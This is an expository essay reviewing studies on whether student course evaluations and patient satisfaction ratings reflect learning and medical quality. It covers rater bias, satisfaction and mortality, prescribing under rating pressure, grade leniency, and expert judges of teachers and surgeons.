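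The length of the lectures may explain the difference. Almost anyone can pay attention to a poor speaker for five minutes, but fewer people can do it for an hour, so a lecturer who holds their attention teaches them things they would otherwise miss. If so, a university would be wrong to remove the effect of delivery from its ratings entirely, or to assume that students give delivery the right weight when they rate. Suppose that a lively manner adds 2 marks to students' exam results and that covering the whole syllabus adds 6. Students who can't tell how much a lively lecturer has left out will prefer her course to a dull colleague's complete one, although they would score 4 marks lower.

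### The teacher's gender

It is a clearer case of error if students rate a man and a woman differently for the same work. Lillian MacNell, Adam Driscoll and Andrea Hunt tested this in *What's in a Name* (2015) by randomly varying whether students in an online course believed their teacher was a man or a woman. Students gave lower ratings to teachers they believed were women. The study had only a few dozen students, however, so a handful of harsh raters could have had a large effect on the result.

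In 2017, Anne Boring also reported a bias in favour of men among students at a French university. But other experiments have found no bias against women, including one by Andersson and colleagues with economics students and two by Binderkrantz and colleagues in Denmark. Researchers have also reported lower ratings for teachers of colour.

Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Sorting’ Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage* that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In an online experiment like MacNell's, the apparent man and the apparent woman behave identically, so any difference in ratings is a response to gender alone. This design only works if students never see or hear the teacher, so it can't be used for most teaching. In an ordinary classroom, researchers can randomly assign students to male and female teachers, who may teach differently.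 A gap in ratings is then evidence of bias only if we assume that the men and women teach equally well.

Some evidence supports that assumption. Ayllón and colleagues cite a study by Carrell, Page and West at the Air Force Academy, where female students did somewhat better with female teachers and male students somewhat worse. The two effects cancelled out in students' overall performance.

The other explanation is that students differ in how biased they are. Ayllón and colleagues analysed 263,460 ratings that 15,862 students at the University of Girona in Spain gave their teachers between 2015 and 2022. Because most students had rated several teachers and each teacher had many raters, the researchers could estimate how generous each student was to male and to female teachers, compared with other students who had rated the same teachers. They defined a student's bias as the difference between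 these two estimates.

Estimates of a student's bias are very noisy when they are based on only a few ratings. To remove the noise, Ayllón and colleagues randomly split the teachers into two halves, estimated every student's bias in each half, and kept only the variation common to both. The standard deviation of bias fell from 0.609 to 0.207, so only about 12% of the variance in the original estimates reflected real differences between students. Those differences were still substantial. A student whose bias was one standard deviation above average would rate men 0.207 standard deviations higher, relative to women, than the average student would. The researchers equate this with being 16 percentage points more likely to take a point off a woman's score than off a man's.

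Female students were less biased in favour of male teachers than male students were, by 0.075 standard deviations, and were more likely to have female teachers. At Girona, women taught 48% of the classes that female students took and 34% of those that male students took. In a separate survey of 359 American undergraduates, students with more sexist attitudes had taken fewer courses from women, even after the researchers allowed for major and gender. Women may therefore teach fewer of the students who would rate them most unfairly. This does not protect a woman who teaches in a field with many such students, and Ayllón and colleagues found more sexist attitudes among business and economics students than among those in arts and communications.

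This sorting may be why the women at Girona did not have lower ratings overall. Their raw average was slightly, but not significantly, higher than the men's. Among teachers of similar age and job security who taught the same students, women received ratings 0.044 standard deviations lower than men did. If the men and women were equally effective, this difference is an estimate of the average bias against women.

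A bias of that size can't explain why ratings predict learning so poorly. If teachers' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale, gender would account for about 0.5% of the variance between teachers. A woman could still lose a promotion because of the bias if her university uses a strict cut-off and her rating is just below it.

Students differed more in general generosity, which had a standard deviation of 0.34, than in bias. In a class of 30 randomly chosen students, most of this variation would cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.06 in the class average, compared with 0.12 in a seminar of eight. But students choose their classes, and similar students tend to make similar choices, so a teacher may face ungenerous raters year after year. At Girona, 29.4% of the women teachers whose students were predicted to be least generous to them were in the bottom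 quarter of all ratings, compared with 17.3% of those whose students were predicted to be most generous.

Unlike the feeling of learning, this error can be estimated from past ratings, so a university could partly correct it. Ayllón and colleagues subtracted the predicted generosity of each woman's students from her average rating, and the gap between women with generous and ungenerous students disappeared. The method resembles adjusting hospital scores for differences between patients, but it relies on students' habits staying the same and on men and women being equally effective. The researchers also predicted bias less accurately than generosity, and students' later bias was only about half as large as predicted.

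### Comfort and communication

Even snacks can affect ratings. Hessler and colleagues found in 2018 that giving students cookies during a course session affected how they evaluated the teaching, and Youmans and Jee reported in 2007 that chocolate had a similar effect. Snacks aren't part of teaching, so their influence on these ratings is an error. It's harder to say whether a similar influence on hospital ratings would be an error, because patients eat and sleep in the hospital and depend on the staff for almost everything.

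Cristobal Young and Xinxiang Chen (2020) studied how patients' satisfaction with American hospitals relates to hospitality, which patients can see, and to medical quality, which they mostly can't. Satisfaction was much more closely related to communication with nurses than to the hospital's death rate. Quiet rooms also mattered more than technical quality. Young and Chen describe this as a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing improves people's opinion of everything else. Since medical care is a credence good, patients may well judge it by what they have seen of the nurses and the room.

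However, the comparison exaggerates the difference. Patients rate nurses, noise and the hospital as a whole in the same survey, so in a region where people rate everything highly, all three scores rise together. Death rates come from separate, noisy records, and a patient who recovered cannot know how many others died. The study is also observational. Still, measurement alone seems unlikely to explain why patients' ratings are so much more closely related to the nurses' manner than to death rates.

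In *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, Deslauriers and McCarty explain their physics experiment by writing that we want a doctor's treatment to cure the disease, not just to make us feel that it is being cured. The comparison is fair for a student with an exam to pass. But much of medicine can't cure, and a patient with a chronic or terminal illness may reasonably care a great deal about feeling better and being treated kindly.

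Good communication can also improve the medical result. In Doyle and colleagues' review, patients were more likely to follow their treatment when their doctors had been trained in communication. If 60 out of 100 patients would otherwise have followed it, the reported effect would raise that to about 71. A rating that rises because a doctor explains things well may therefore be evidence of better health to come, even if the patient can't judge the prescription. The benefit depends on whether the prescription was right, since patients who trust a doctor are presumably more likely to follow her bad advice too.

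## Does pursuing higher ratings make teaching or care worse?

Teachers can try to raise their ratings by giving generous grades, and doctors by prescribing what patients ask for. Critics fear that tying careers and budgets to ratings encourages this. They make three claims: that satisfied people fare worse, that granting people's wishes harms them and raises ratings, and that rewarding ratings changes what professionals do. Each claim needs its own evidence, since one can be true without the others. There is good reason to think that professionals lose some goodwill when they refuse requests or give low grades. The evidence that satisfied patients die sooner is much weaker, and few studies have tested how doctors or teachers respond when ratings affect their pay.

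### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey that follows American adults for two years. In the first year, 51,946 adults who had recently seen a doctor rated their care from 0 to 10 and said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers combined the five answers into a satisfaction score and compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, smoking, illness and earlier use of health care.

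In the second year, care for the most satisfied patients cost 8.8% more in total, and their prescription drugs cost 9.1% more. They had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. Their odds of an emergency department visit were 8% lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

Fenton and colleagues also had death records for 36,428 of the patients, of whom 1,396 died over an average follow-up of 3.9 years. The most satisfied patients had a hazard ratio for death of 1.26 compared with the least satisfied (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). The hazard is the death rate among patients still alive at a given moment, so the most satisfied died at a rate 26% higher. If 38 of every 1,000 of the least satisfied patients died during the follow-up, about 48 of every 1,000 of the most satisfied would.

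Fenton and colleagues suggested that satisfied patients may receive more treatment they don't need, some of which harms them. But they did not measure what patients had asked for or whether any treatment was unnecessary. The risk of death also didn't rise steadily with satisfaction. The two middle groups had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, neither distinguishable from 1.

### Illness, timing and generous answers

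*Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the journal by Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), proposed several methodological reasons why patients who give higher ratings might also have more admissions, higher spending and more deaths. Critics have suggested that sick patients see their doctors more, get more of their time and rate them higher, but also die sooner whatever their doctors do. Fenton and colleagues had anticipated this explanation and repeated their analysis without 5,754 patients who had poor self-rated health and chronic disease. The hazard ratio for death rose to 1.44, although this explanation would lead us to expect it to fall.

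Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the same data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They separated deaths that medical care might have prevented, which they called amenable, from deaths it could not have prevented, such as those from late-stage pancreatic cancer. Hays (2015), one of the team, gives the figures in a talk titled *Can patients be satisfied to death?* Only 21% of the 1,287 deaths analysed were amenable. The most satisfied patients had a hazard ratio of 1.26 for the other deaths (statistically significant) and 1.23 for the amenable deaths (not significant).

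Hays takes this as evidence against the idea that doctors harm patients by pleasing them, since the significant association was with deaths that care could not have prevented. But the two ratios are almost the same. The ratio for preventable deaths is not significant because it is based on only about 270 deaths, and its p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.9. The classification also identifies deaths that good care can prevent, which may not be the same as deaths that unnecessary care can cause. A patient who died of a side effect might be in either category.

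Two other results from the reanalysis weaken the overtreatment theory more. More than half of the patients moved to a different satisfaction group within a year, and those who stayed in the top group had a hazard ratio of only 1.09 compared with those who stayed in the bottom one. If pleasing patients were dangerous, the consistently satisfied patients should have been at the greatest risk. This estimate is imprecise too, but it doesn't support the theory. Of the five survey questions, only the one about spending enough time had a significant association with death. Very ill patients need long appointments, so this result fits the illness explanation better than the overtreatment one.

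Hays and several of his co-authors helped develop the family of surveys that includes HCAHPS, so they have a stake in defending it. Fenton's team returned to the question with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which followed 92,952 adults from the same survey for up to two years, during which 907 died. The new sample covered 2000 to 2015, including the years that Fenton and colleagues had already studied, so it was not a fully independent test.

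When Jerant and colleagues adjusted only for characteristics such as age, income and insurance, the most satisfied patients were no more likely to die than the least satisfied (odds ratio 0.91). When they also adjusted for how healthy patients said they were, the odds ratio was 1.57, and the odds of death rose steadily with satisfaction across the four groups. Adjusting for smoking, chronic diseases and use of health care as well barely changed the ratio (1.59). The association appeared only in women, which nobody had predicted.

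If satisfied patients had been sicker, adjusting for health should have weakened the association. But satisfied patients reported better health than other patients, and the association appeared only in comparisons between people who reported similar health. The researchers argue that this counts against the illness explanation, though they accept that something they didn't measure could still account for the association.

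However, people who rate their doctors generously may also rate their own health generously. Suppose that 1% of people in good health die within two years, compared with 3% of people in poor health. If, among patients who report good health, one in ten of the dissatisfied and three in ten of the satisfied are really in poor health, then 1.2% of the dissatisfied patients and 1.6% of the satisfied ones will die. Satisfaction would seem to raise the risk of death even though it had no effect, but only once the analysis adjusted for self-reported health. Adjusting for diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays made no difference, so this can't be the whole explanation unless those records also failed to show who was really ill. But it is at least as plausible as the idea that doctors' kindness led to so many deaths.

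Positive answers to other questions in the same survey, however, were associated with lower mortality. *Primary Care Attributes and Mortality* (Jerant, Fenton and Franks, 2012) covers 52,241 adults who were asked whether their usual clinic handled new problems, provided preventive care, made referrals, opened at night or on weekends, and listened to them when choosing treatments. Those who reported all five had a hazard ratio for death of 0.79 compared with those who reported none or had no usual clinic. When the researchers excluded people with no usual clinic, the ratio was similar (0.81) but no longer statistically significant. In *Mortality among Patients with Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Meterko, Wright and colleagues, 2010), heart attack patients who reported more patient-centred care had slightly lower mortality over the following year. Hospitals with higher ratings also tend to have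 fewer deaths after surgery.

The remaining evidence is a statistical association between higher satisfaction and higher mortality among individual patients in one survey, and it depends on adjusting for patients' own reports of their health. That is enough reason not to treat satisfaction as proof of good care, but it is not good evidence that satisfying patients causes more of them to die.

### Does refusing a request lower a doctor's rating?

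Coughs and colds are a good test of whether patients reward doctors for giving them what they want. Most are viral, so antibiotics rarely help, and they can cause side effects and antibiotic resistance. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction in Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) examined 8,437 online consultations with 85 doctors. Patients gave five stars to 90.9% of the consultations that ended with an antibiotic, 86.0% of those that ended with some other medicine, and 72.5% of those that ended with no prescription. Most of the difference in ratings was therefore between patients who were prescribed any medicine and those who were prescribed none.

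In ordinary clinics, the difference in satisfaction between patients who receive antibiotics and those who don't varies in size. *Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough*, a study in Chinese primary care, reports that patients who received antibiotics had 2.8 times the odds of greater satisfaction. They did not recover significantly faster, but by their own estimates they recovered about two days sooner on average (6.1 days against 8.3), which, if real, would be a good reason to be pleased. In Sri Lanka, *Point-prevalence survey of outpatient antibiotic prescription at a tertiary medical center* reports an odds ratio of 1.9, of borderline statistical significance. Only 22% of the patients given an antibiotic knew that they had one, so most can't have been grateful for the antibiotic itself. The doctors who prescribed one may have differed in other ways, such as prescribing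 more medicines or taking the illness more seriously.

*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* studied adults with coughs in several countries and distinguished patients who hoped for antibiotics from those who expected or asked for them. Overall, 95% were satisfied, and those who got antibiotics were no more satisfied than those who didn't. But patients who had hoped for an antibiotic and left without one had odds of being satisfied that were only 0.39 times as high. If 95% of them would otherwise have been satisfied, this means about 88% were.

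The clinicians in that study were poor at telling which patients were satisfied. Their judgements agreed with patients' answers 89% of the time, but nearly all of that agreement came from assuming that every patient was satisfied. Clinicians' beliefs about patients' views of antibiotics were also strongly associated with whether they prescribed them (odds ratio 12). Doctors may therefore prescribe to satisfy a wish that the patient doesn't have.

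These comparisons can't establish that the prescription caused the satisfaction, because patients who get antibiotics may be sicker or may have doctors who differ in other ways. Trials can do better by assigning patients to different prescribing strategies, such as delayed prescriptions, which patients use only if they don't improve within a few days. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* reports that two British studies found lower satisfaction with delayed prescriptions, but only one of the differences was significant. A study in New Zealand found slightly higher satisfaction, and one in Spain found no significant difference between delayed and immediate prescriptions. Doctors can therefore probably cut antibiotic use this way with little or no drop in their ratings, though a patient given a delayed prescription has not been refused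 antibiotics.

Refusals seem to lower ratings more. *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction* (Jerant, Fenton and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,319 visits to family doctors in California. Patients made at least one request in about two thirds of the visits, and doctors granted about 85% of the requests. Patients' satisfaction was about 20 percentile points lower when doctors refused a referral or a new medicine other than a painkiller, and about 10 points lower when they refused a painkiller or a laboratory test. The researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics, but demanding patients may both make more unreasonable requests and give lower ratings. When a doctor refuses curtly, patients may also mind the curtness more than the refusal.

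A doctor can still refuse requests fairly often without lowering their average rating much. If a refusal lowers a patient's rating by 20 points and the doctor refuses something in one visit out of ten, the average falls by only 2 points. This may help explain the results of Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, who compared the patients of 100,743 primary care clinicians in the United States. They used Medicare claims to estimate how often each clinician's patients received eight services that usually bring no benefit, such as scans for ordinary back pain and prostate tests for men over 75.

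The ratings came from a separate sample of patients, with very little overlap. This matters because patients who love medical care may both seek more tests and give higher ratings. In a study of individuals, like that of Fenton and colleagues, they would create an association between treatment and satisfaction even if doctors gained nothing by ordering more. Using different patients for the two measures removes most of that problem.

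Clinicians in the tenth whose patients received the least low-value care scored an average of 9.16 out of 10 for overall care, compared with 9.13 for those in the tenth whose patients received the most. Ratings of the personal doctor averaged 9.47 in both groups. The only notable difference was in waiting times, where the group with the most low-value care scored 0.45 points lower. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that overworked or badly organised practices may order tests instead of spending time on a patient's problem.

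This is the best evidence that doctors don't need wasteful care to get good ratings. It is observational, though, and patients may choose doctors who share their taste for tests. Few patients would think to request some of the eight services, such as a hormone test for people with kidney disease. Ordering many of these services might not improve a doctor's ratings, even if agreeing to every request for antibiotics would improve them a little. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a narrative review, cites evidence that patients are less satisfied with practices that prescribe few antibiotics. It also links high satisfaction to information and reassurance, so some doctors may be able to make up the loss by explaining their decisions.

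### Opioids and satisfaction

American doctors often blamed satisfaction surveys for pressure to prescribe opioid painkillers, which relieve severe pain but can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. As with antibiotics, the findings depend on whether researchers compare patients or institutions.

*Prescription Opioid Use and Satisfaction With Care Among Adults With Musculoskeletal Conditions* (Sites, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) used the same national survey as Fenton and colleagues. Patients who filled several opioid prescriptions had about one and a half times the odds of being highly satisfied, compared with those who took none. These patients might have been pleased to get the drugs, but they might also have found a doctor they trusted before starting long-term treatment.

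Lee, Hu and colleagues (2017) compared 47 hospitals in Michigan in *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores on Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems Survey*. Hospitals whose surgeons prescribed more opioids after operations did not get better scores for managing pain. With only 47 hospitals, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but it gave hospitals little reason to expect that prescribing more opioids would raise their scores.

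Neither study randomly assigned patients to receive opioids or not, so neither can establish how the drugs affected ratings. Satisfaction measured soon after treatment would also miss much of the harm, since addiction takes time to develop. Training AI systems on users' immediate approval could likewise miss harms that appear later.

### What happened when Medicare paid for ratings?

Even if patients rate doctors higher for bad care, paying for ratings does harm only if doctors respond to the incentive. Medicare's incentive for hospitals is small. In the 2014 fiscal year, the HCAHPS patient survey accounted for 30% of a hospital's performance score (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2015, *Should Health Care Providers be Accountable for Patients’ Care Experiences?*). It later fell to a quarter, while the share of payments that Medicare withheld rose to 2%. Pain management was one of eight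 survey measures, so it determined roughly 2% × ¼ × ⅛ of a hospital's Medicare payments, or about 60 cents per $1,000.

However, hospitals and clinics can pass on a much stronger incentive to individual doctors, and many doctors believe that their pay depends on ratings. Fenton and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues in which doctors whose pay was more closely tied to satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain, which usually gets better without them. The pay incentive may have changed what these doctors ordered, but practices that pay for satisfaction may also differ from others in many ways, including whether they own a scanner.

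Zgierska, Rabago and Miller (2014), in *Impact of patient satisfaction ratings on physicians and clinical care*, surveyed 155 American doctors. Almost half believed that pressure for better scores promoted inappropriate care. The doctors knew their own workplaces, but those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and the researchers did not check this belief against medical records.

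Anhang Price and colleagues, who helped develop the surveys, wrote in 2015 that they knew of no published evidence that doctors or hospitals got higher scores by providing inappropriate care. They pointed out that patients' assessments depended more on how doctors communicated than on whether patients got the treatment they wanted. Doctors can refuse a request without offending the patient, for example by asking why the patient wants a test, proposing an alternative, or offering to reconsider if the symptoms persist. Discussing a request this way takes time. Fenton and colleagues note that patient-centred visits tend to be longer, and a doctor with ten minutes for each patient may find it quicker to write the prescription.

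*Patient Hospital Experience Improved Modestly, But No Evidence Medicare Incentives Promoted Meaningful Gains* (Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues, 2017) found that hospitals' ratings were already improving before the incentive payments began, and that the payments did not speed up the improvement. If the payments had changed hospitals' behaviour much, ratings should at least have risen faster. An incentive this weak is unlikely to have caused widespread overtreatment, though some hospitals may have reacted more strongly than the average suggests.

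The pain questions caused the most concern. Patients reported how often staff controlled their pain well and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Critics argued that a hospital could score well on the second question only by prescribing freely. In 2016 CMS decided to remove these questions from the payment formula, starting in fiscal year 2018. It said it knew of no scientific studies linking the scores to opioid prescribing, but wanted to remove any pressure doctors might feel. In 2018 it replaced them with questions about whether staff had talked with patients about their pain, then dropped those too, starting with patients discharged in October 2019.

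It is hard to tell whether the withdrawal changed opioid prescribing. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, pharmacies dispensed about 81 opioid prescriptions for every 100 Americans in 2012 and about 59 in 2017. Most of the fall came before the payment change took effect in October 2017, and in the meantime the agency issued stricter prescribing guidelines and many states limited prescriptions. Researchers who simply compared prescribing before and after the withdrawal would attribute to it a decline that was already under way. They could instead compare hospitals in the payment programme with exempt ones, such as small rural hospitals, over the same years.

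Since the pain questions were withdrawn, the national survey has also had no question that would reveal a hospital where patients are left in pain because staff are too cautious. Untreated pain is a failure of care, and patients know better than anyone whether staff relieved it.

### Do generous grades raise ratings?

Students who expect higher grades tend to give higher ratings. They may be rewarding a lenient teacher. Good teaching could also raise both, since students who learn more earn better grades and have reason to rate the teacher well. Or students who were already interested in the subject might work harder, do better and enjoy the course more. The correlation between grades and ratings is consistent with all three explanations.

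*Do Higher Grades Lead to Favorable Student Evaluations?* (Isely and Singh, 2005) compares different classes of the same teacher, for teachers who had taught a course more than once. Teachers received higher ratings in classes where students expected better grades relative to their previous ones. A fixed difference in teaching talent can't explain this result, because each teacher is compared only with themselves. But teachers have good and bad semesters, so the students in those classes may have learned more.

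In *Effects of grades and disconfirmed grade expectancies on students' evaluations of their instructor* (1972), Holmes told some students who had earned an A or a B that their grade was one letter lower, and told others their true grade. Students given the false low grades rated the teacher less favourably. Both groups had taken the same course, so better teaching can't explain the difference. But a shockingly low grade may provoke more anger than an expected C, and the experiment is better evidence that disappointing students lowers ratings than that giving everyone an A raises them.

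The closest thing to a college-wide experiment took place at Wellesley, a women's college in Massachusetts. From 2004, the college capped the average grade in most of its introductory and intermediate courses at a B+. In *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) compared departments that the cap affected more with those it affected less. Most humanities and social science departments had been grading above the cap and had to lower their grades. Economics and the sciences were already below it, so their grades hardly had to change.

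The researchers compared changes over time in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if ratings had fallen by 0.3 points in the departments that had to cut grades and 0.1 points in the others, the estimated effect of the cap would be a drop of 0.2 points. The comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between departments and of changes that affected the whole college. It assumes that ratings in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the cap.

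Ratings of professors fell in the departments that had to lower their grades. The college imposed the cap on grades, so a sudden decline in teaching is unlikely to explain the drop. Lenient grading had probably raised some of the earlier ratings. But enrolment in those departments fell too, so the mix of students filling in the forms may have changed, and some may have blamed their professors for an unpopular rule. The results also come from a single selective college.

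Good teaching may still earn both high grades and high ratings in many courses. These studies show only that it doesn't fully explain why the two occur together. At Bocconi and the Naval Academy, highly rated teachers tended to prepare students less well for later courses, which is also consistent with leniency contributing to high ratings.

Generous grades may harm learning by making study seem unnecessary. In *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation?* (2010), Babcock compared courses at the University of California, San Diego, and estimated that students would study about half as much when they expected an average grade of A as when they expected an average of C, for the same course and teacher. However, students may have expected better grades in semesters when the material was easier, which would let them study less without learning less.

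### Do ratings make teachers grade more generously?

If leniency raises ratings and ratings decide promotions, teachers have a motive to be lenient. It is harder to establish whether they act on it. Rojstaczer and Healy (2012), in *Where A Is Ordinary*, estimated that A's rose from about 15% of American college grades in 1960 to 43% by 2008. Universities came to rely more on student ratings over much of the same period. But they also came to depend more on tuition fees and to compete harder for students, and much of the early rise in grades came in the 1960s and early 1970s, when a male student who failed could lose his deferment from the Vietnam War draft.

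Wellesley's experience suggests another motive for lenient grading. Departments that had to lower their grades received lower ratings and also lost students and majors. A department that needs students to justify its budget would have reason to grade generously even if the college abolished its rating forms. To isolate the effect of ratings, researchers would need universities to start or stop using them in promotion decisions at different times, and see whether grades changed.

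Some universities might prefer to keep the ratings and subtract the part that expected grades predict. This would reduce the reward for leniency, but it would also penalise a teacher whose students expect high grades because they have learned a lot. A common exam marked by someone else would help to tell lenient teachers from effective ones, though most courses don't have one.

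## Do experts judge teachers and doctors more accurately?

Students and patients lack much of the knowledge they would need to judge a course or an operation. Experts know more, but how much this improves their judgements seems to depend on the work. Observers with teaching experience have had only modest success at identifying the teachers whose pupils learn most, and in one set of experiments they did no better than chance. Surgeons were much better at judging other surgeons from videos of their operations, although that finding comes from 20 surgeons and a single procedure.

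### Experienced judges and short videos

In *Do We Know a Successful Teacher When We See One?*, Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioğlu (2011) ran three experiments in which judges watched short clips of maths lessons and tried to tell teachers with high value added from those with low. The task should have been fairly easy. Gargani and Strong (2014) explain in *Can We Identify a Successful Teacher Better, Faster, and Cheaper?* that two of the experiments used eight teachers from a Tennessee school district. Four had been at least half a standard deviation above the district's average in each of the previous three years, and four had been at least that far below it.

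Inglis reports that the judges, who included experienced teachers and head teachers, were right less than half the time across the three experiments, so they would have done at least as well by guessing. Using a research-based observation form did not help. The judges also tended to agree about which teachers were good, so a school that sent two of them to the same lesson would probably have been reassured by matching verdicts that were likely to be wrong.

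The experiments can't rule out that judges have a modest ability to spot good teaching. When judges largely agree, one charming but ineffective teacher can mislead nearly all of them, and with only eight teachers, that greatly affects the result. Recruiting more judges doesn't solve this. The clips were also short, and a judge might learn more from a whole lesson.

Experts can misjudge teaching materials too. Colleagues who observed the e-Proofs that Inglis describes in use had approved of them, and the education technology body JISC awarded £80,000 to develop more after a review and an interview. But students remembered less from the e-Proofs than from a textbook, which researchers discovered only when they tested students again two weeks after they had studied a proof.

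### A form built from test results

The judges' overall verdicts in 2011 did not predict value added, but their answers to some questions about what the teacher did were related to it. Gargani and Strong then developed a new form, the Rapid Assessment of Teacher Effectiveness (RATE). They dropped questions only weakly related to value added and ended up with six, on the lesson's objective, its delivery, the teacher's questioning, clarity, time on task and how well pupils understood. In the later tests, raters watched only the first 20 minutes of a maths lesson.

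Five pairs of raters tried versions of the form on the eight Tennessee teachers, and each pair put six of the eight in the right group. Gargani and Strong calculated a 0.001 probability of this happening by chance. But their calculation assumes the five results are independent, and every pair watched the same teachers. A pair that guessed would get at least six right about 24% of the time, and if raters have similar tastes, five pairs may provide little more evidence than one. Gargani and Strong also used these teachers to refine the form, which would tend to make it look more accurate than it is.

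Gargani and Strong then tested their form on 27 teachers, nearly all of them new to the study and many close to average. Three research assistants' combined scores put 21 of the 27 (78%) on the correct side of the district's average, and six science teachers' combined scores put 19 (70%) there. Guessing would get about 14 right. The research assistants' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with that year's value added, and the science teachers' scores had a correlation of 0.20. Teaching experience therefore gave no obvious advantage, though a difference of two teachers could easily be chance. The form may have helped by directing raters' attention to things related to learning. But Gargani and Strong tested their own form in a single district, so an independent team would need to repeat the test elsewhere.

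### Trained observers

The Measures of Effective Teaching project, whose pupil surveys were modestly related to test gains, also tested observation forms on a much larger scale. According to *Initial Year 2 Findings from the Measures of Effective Teaching Project*, nearly 3,000 teachers volunteered, and the project collected more than 20,000 lesson videos for trained observers to score.

Gargani and Strong compiled the project's results for four observation forms in primary school maths, with four observations of each teacher. The scores correlated at 0.09 to 0.27 with the teacher's value added in a single year. They correlated at 0.12 to 0.34 with an estimate of the lasting part of a teacher's value added, which removes some of the noise. These correlations are no higher than some estimates for student ratings at universities.

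Inglis cites an analysis of the project's data by Gill and colleagues, in which scores for classroom management predicted value added best, with an adjusted correlation of 0.28, and scores for content understanding predicted it worst, at 0.13. This is odd if expertise makes raters more accurate, because judging content takes knowledge of the subject, while almost anyone can see whether a class is under control.

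Observers may need to see more of each teacher. In *Examining High and Low Value-Added Mathematics Instruction*, Hill, Blazar and colleagues (2013) had 12 trained raters watch at least five lessons of about an hour from each of 27 teachers in three American districts. Each district had three teachers from each of the top, middle and bottom fifths for value added. To prepare, the raters watched other teachers from the top and bottom of the rankings and looked for features that might explain their scores. They then took notes on the 27 teachers, discussed each one in groups and agreed on a prediction.

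About half of the raters' predictions were wrong, which is better than the two thirds expected from guessing. But in one district, they misplaced about three quarters of the teachers. Teachers chose which days they were filmed, and the researchers excluded days when classes were preparing for state tests. The raters could therefore have missed differences in test preparation, which might raise scores without better teaching.

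Noise in the value-added scores probably makes observers seem less accurate than they are. Hill and colleagues cite studies in which teachers' scores in consecutive years correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations in the Measures of Effective Teaching project stayed low after researchers corrected for it.

### School principals

Principals see their teachers for years and can draw on pupils' results and parents' complaints as well as lessons. Jacob and Lefgren (2008), in *Can Principals Identify Effective Teachers?*, examined whether this knowledge makes their judgements accurate. Thirteen principals in a western American district rated 202 primary school teachers in confidence, according to the researchers' own summary in Education Next, *When Principals Rate Teachers*. Principals' ratings of how well teachers raised achievement correlated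 with value added at 0.32 in reading and 0.36 in maths.

Principals were better at identifying the best and worst teachers than at distinguishing between those in the middle. Of the teachers they placed in the top group, 69% belonged there in maths and 52% in reading, compared with 26% and 14% expected by chance. They also seem to have given some teachers credit for having able pupils. In reading, their ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with a class's average score and 0.32 with value added.

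The district had been sending exam results to parents every year, so the principals probably knew how each class had done. Those results may explain the principals' accuracy as much as anything they saw in a classroom. In the study, teachers' past value added predicted their pupils' future gains better than the principals' ratings did.

Promising confidentiality probably helped too. Grissom and Loeb (2017) point out that such studies collected low-stakes ratings, whereas teachers receive the ratings in real evaluations. Principals rarely give bad ratings in official evaluations. Gargani and Strong cite a study of more than 36,000 evaluations in which principals rated 97% of teachers "superior" or "excellent". *Do Principals Really Think All Teachers are Effective?*, in Education Next, describes research in which principals distinguished between their teachers in interviews, but their formal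 ratings did not reflect this. The formal ratings of Black teachers were also lower than predicted from the interviews. Using principals' ratings instead of students' would therefore introduce other pressures and possibly another bias.

### Surgeons rating surgeons

The best evidence for expert judgement comes from *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013), which studied 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan. Each surgeon submitted one video of a laparoscopic gastric bypass, a keyhole operation that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose operation they were watching, rated each video for technical skill. The study compared these ratings with outcomes in a registry of 10,343 patients, adjusting complication rates for patients' risks.

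| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter of surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Further operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

Patients of the lowest-rated surgeons were nearly three times as likely to have a complication as patients of the highest-rated. The difference in deaths is less certain because only a handful of patients died in each group. With five surgeons in each quarter, one unusually bad surgeon could also account for much of the gap. Even so, the surgeons who rated them learned something important from a single video that each surgeon had chosen, showing work that patients under anaesthetic could not have seen.

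Better technique may not have caused the whole difference. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* groups surgeons by their ratings for gastric bypass and reports that the top group performed about 240 weight-loss operations a year, compared with about 105 for the bottom group. Surgeons who operate more often may also have more experienced teams, and their patients may get better care on the ward.

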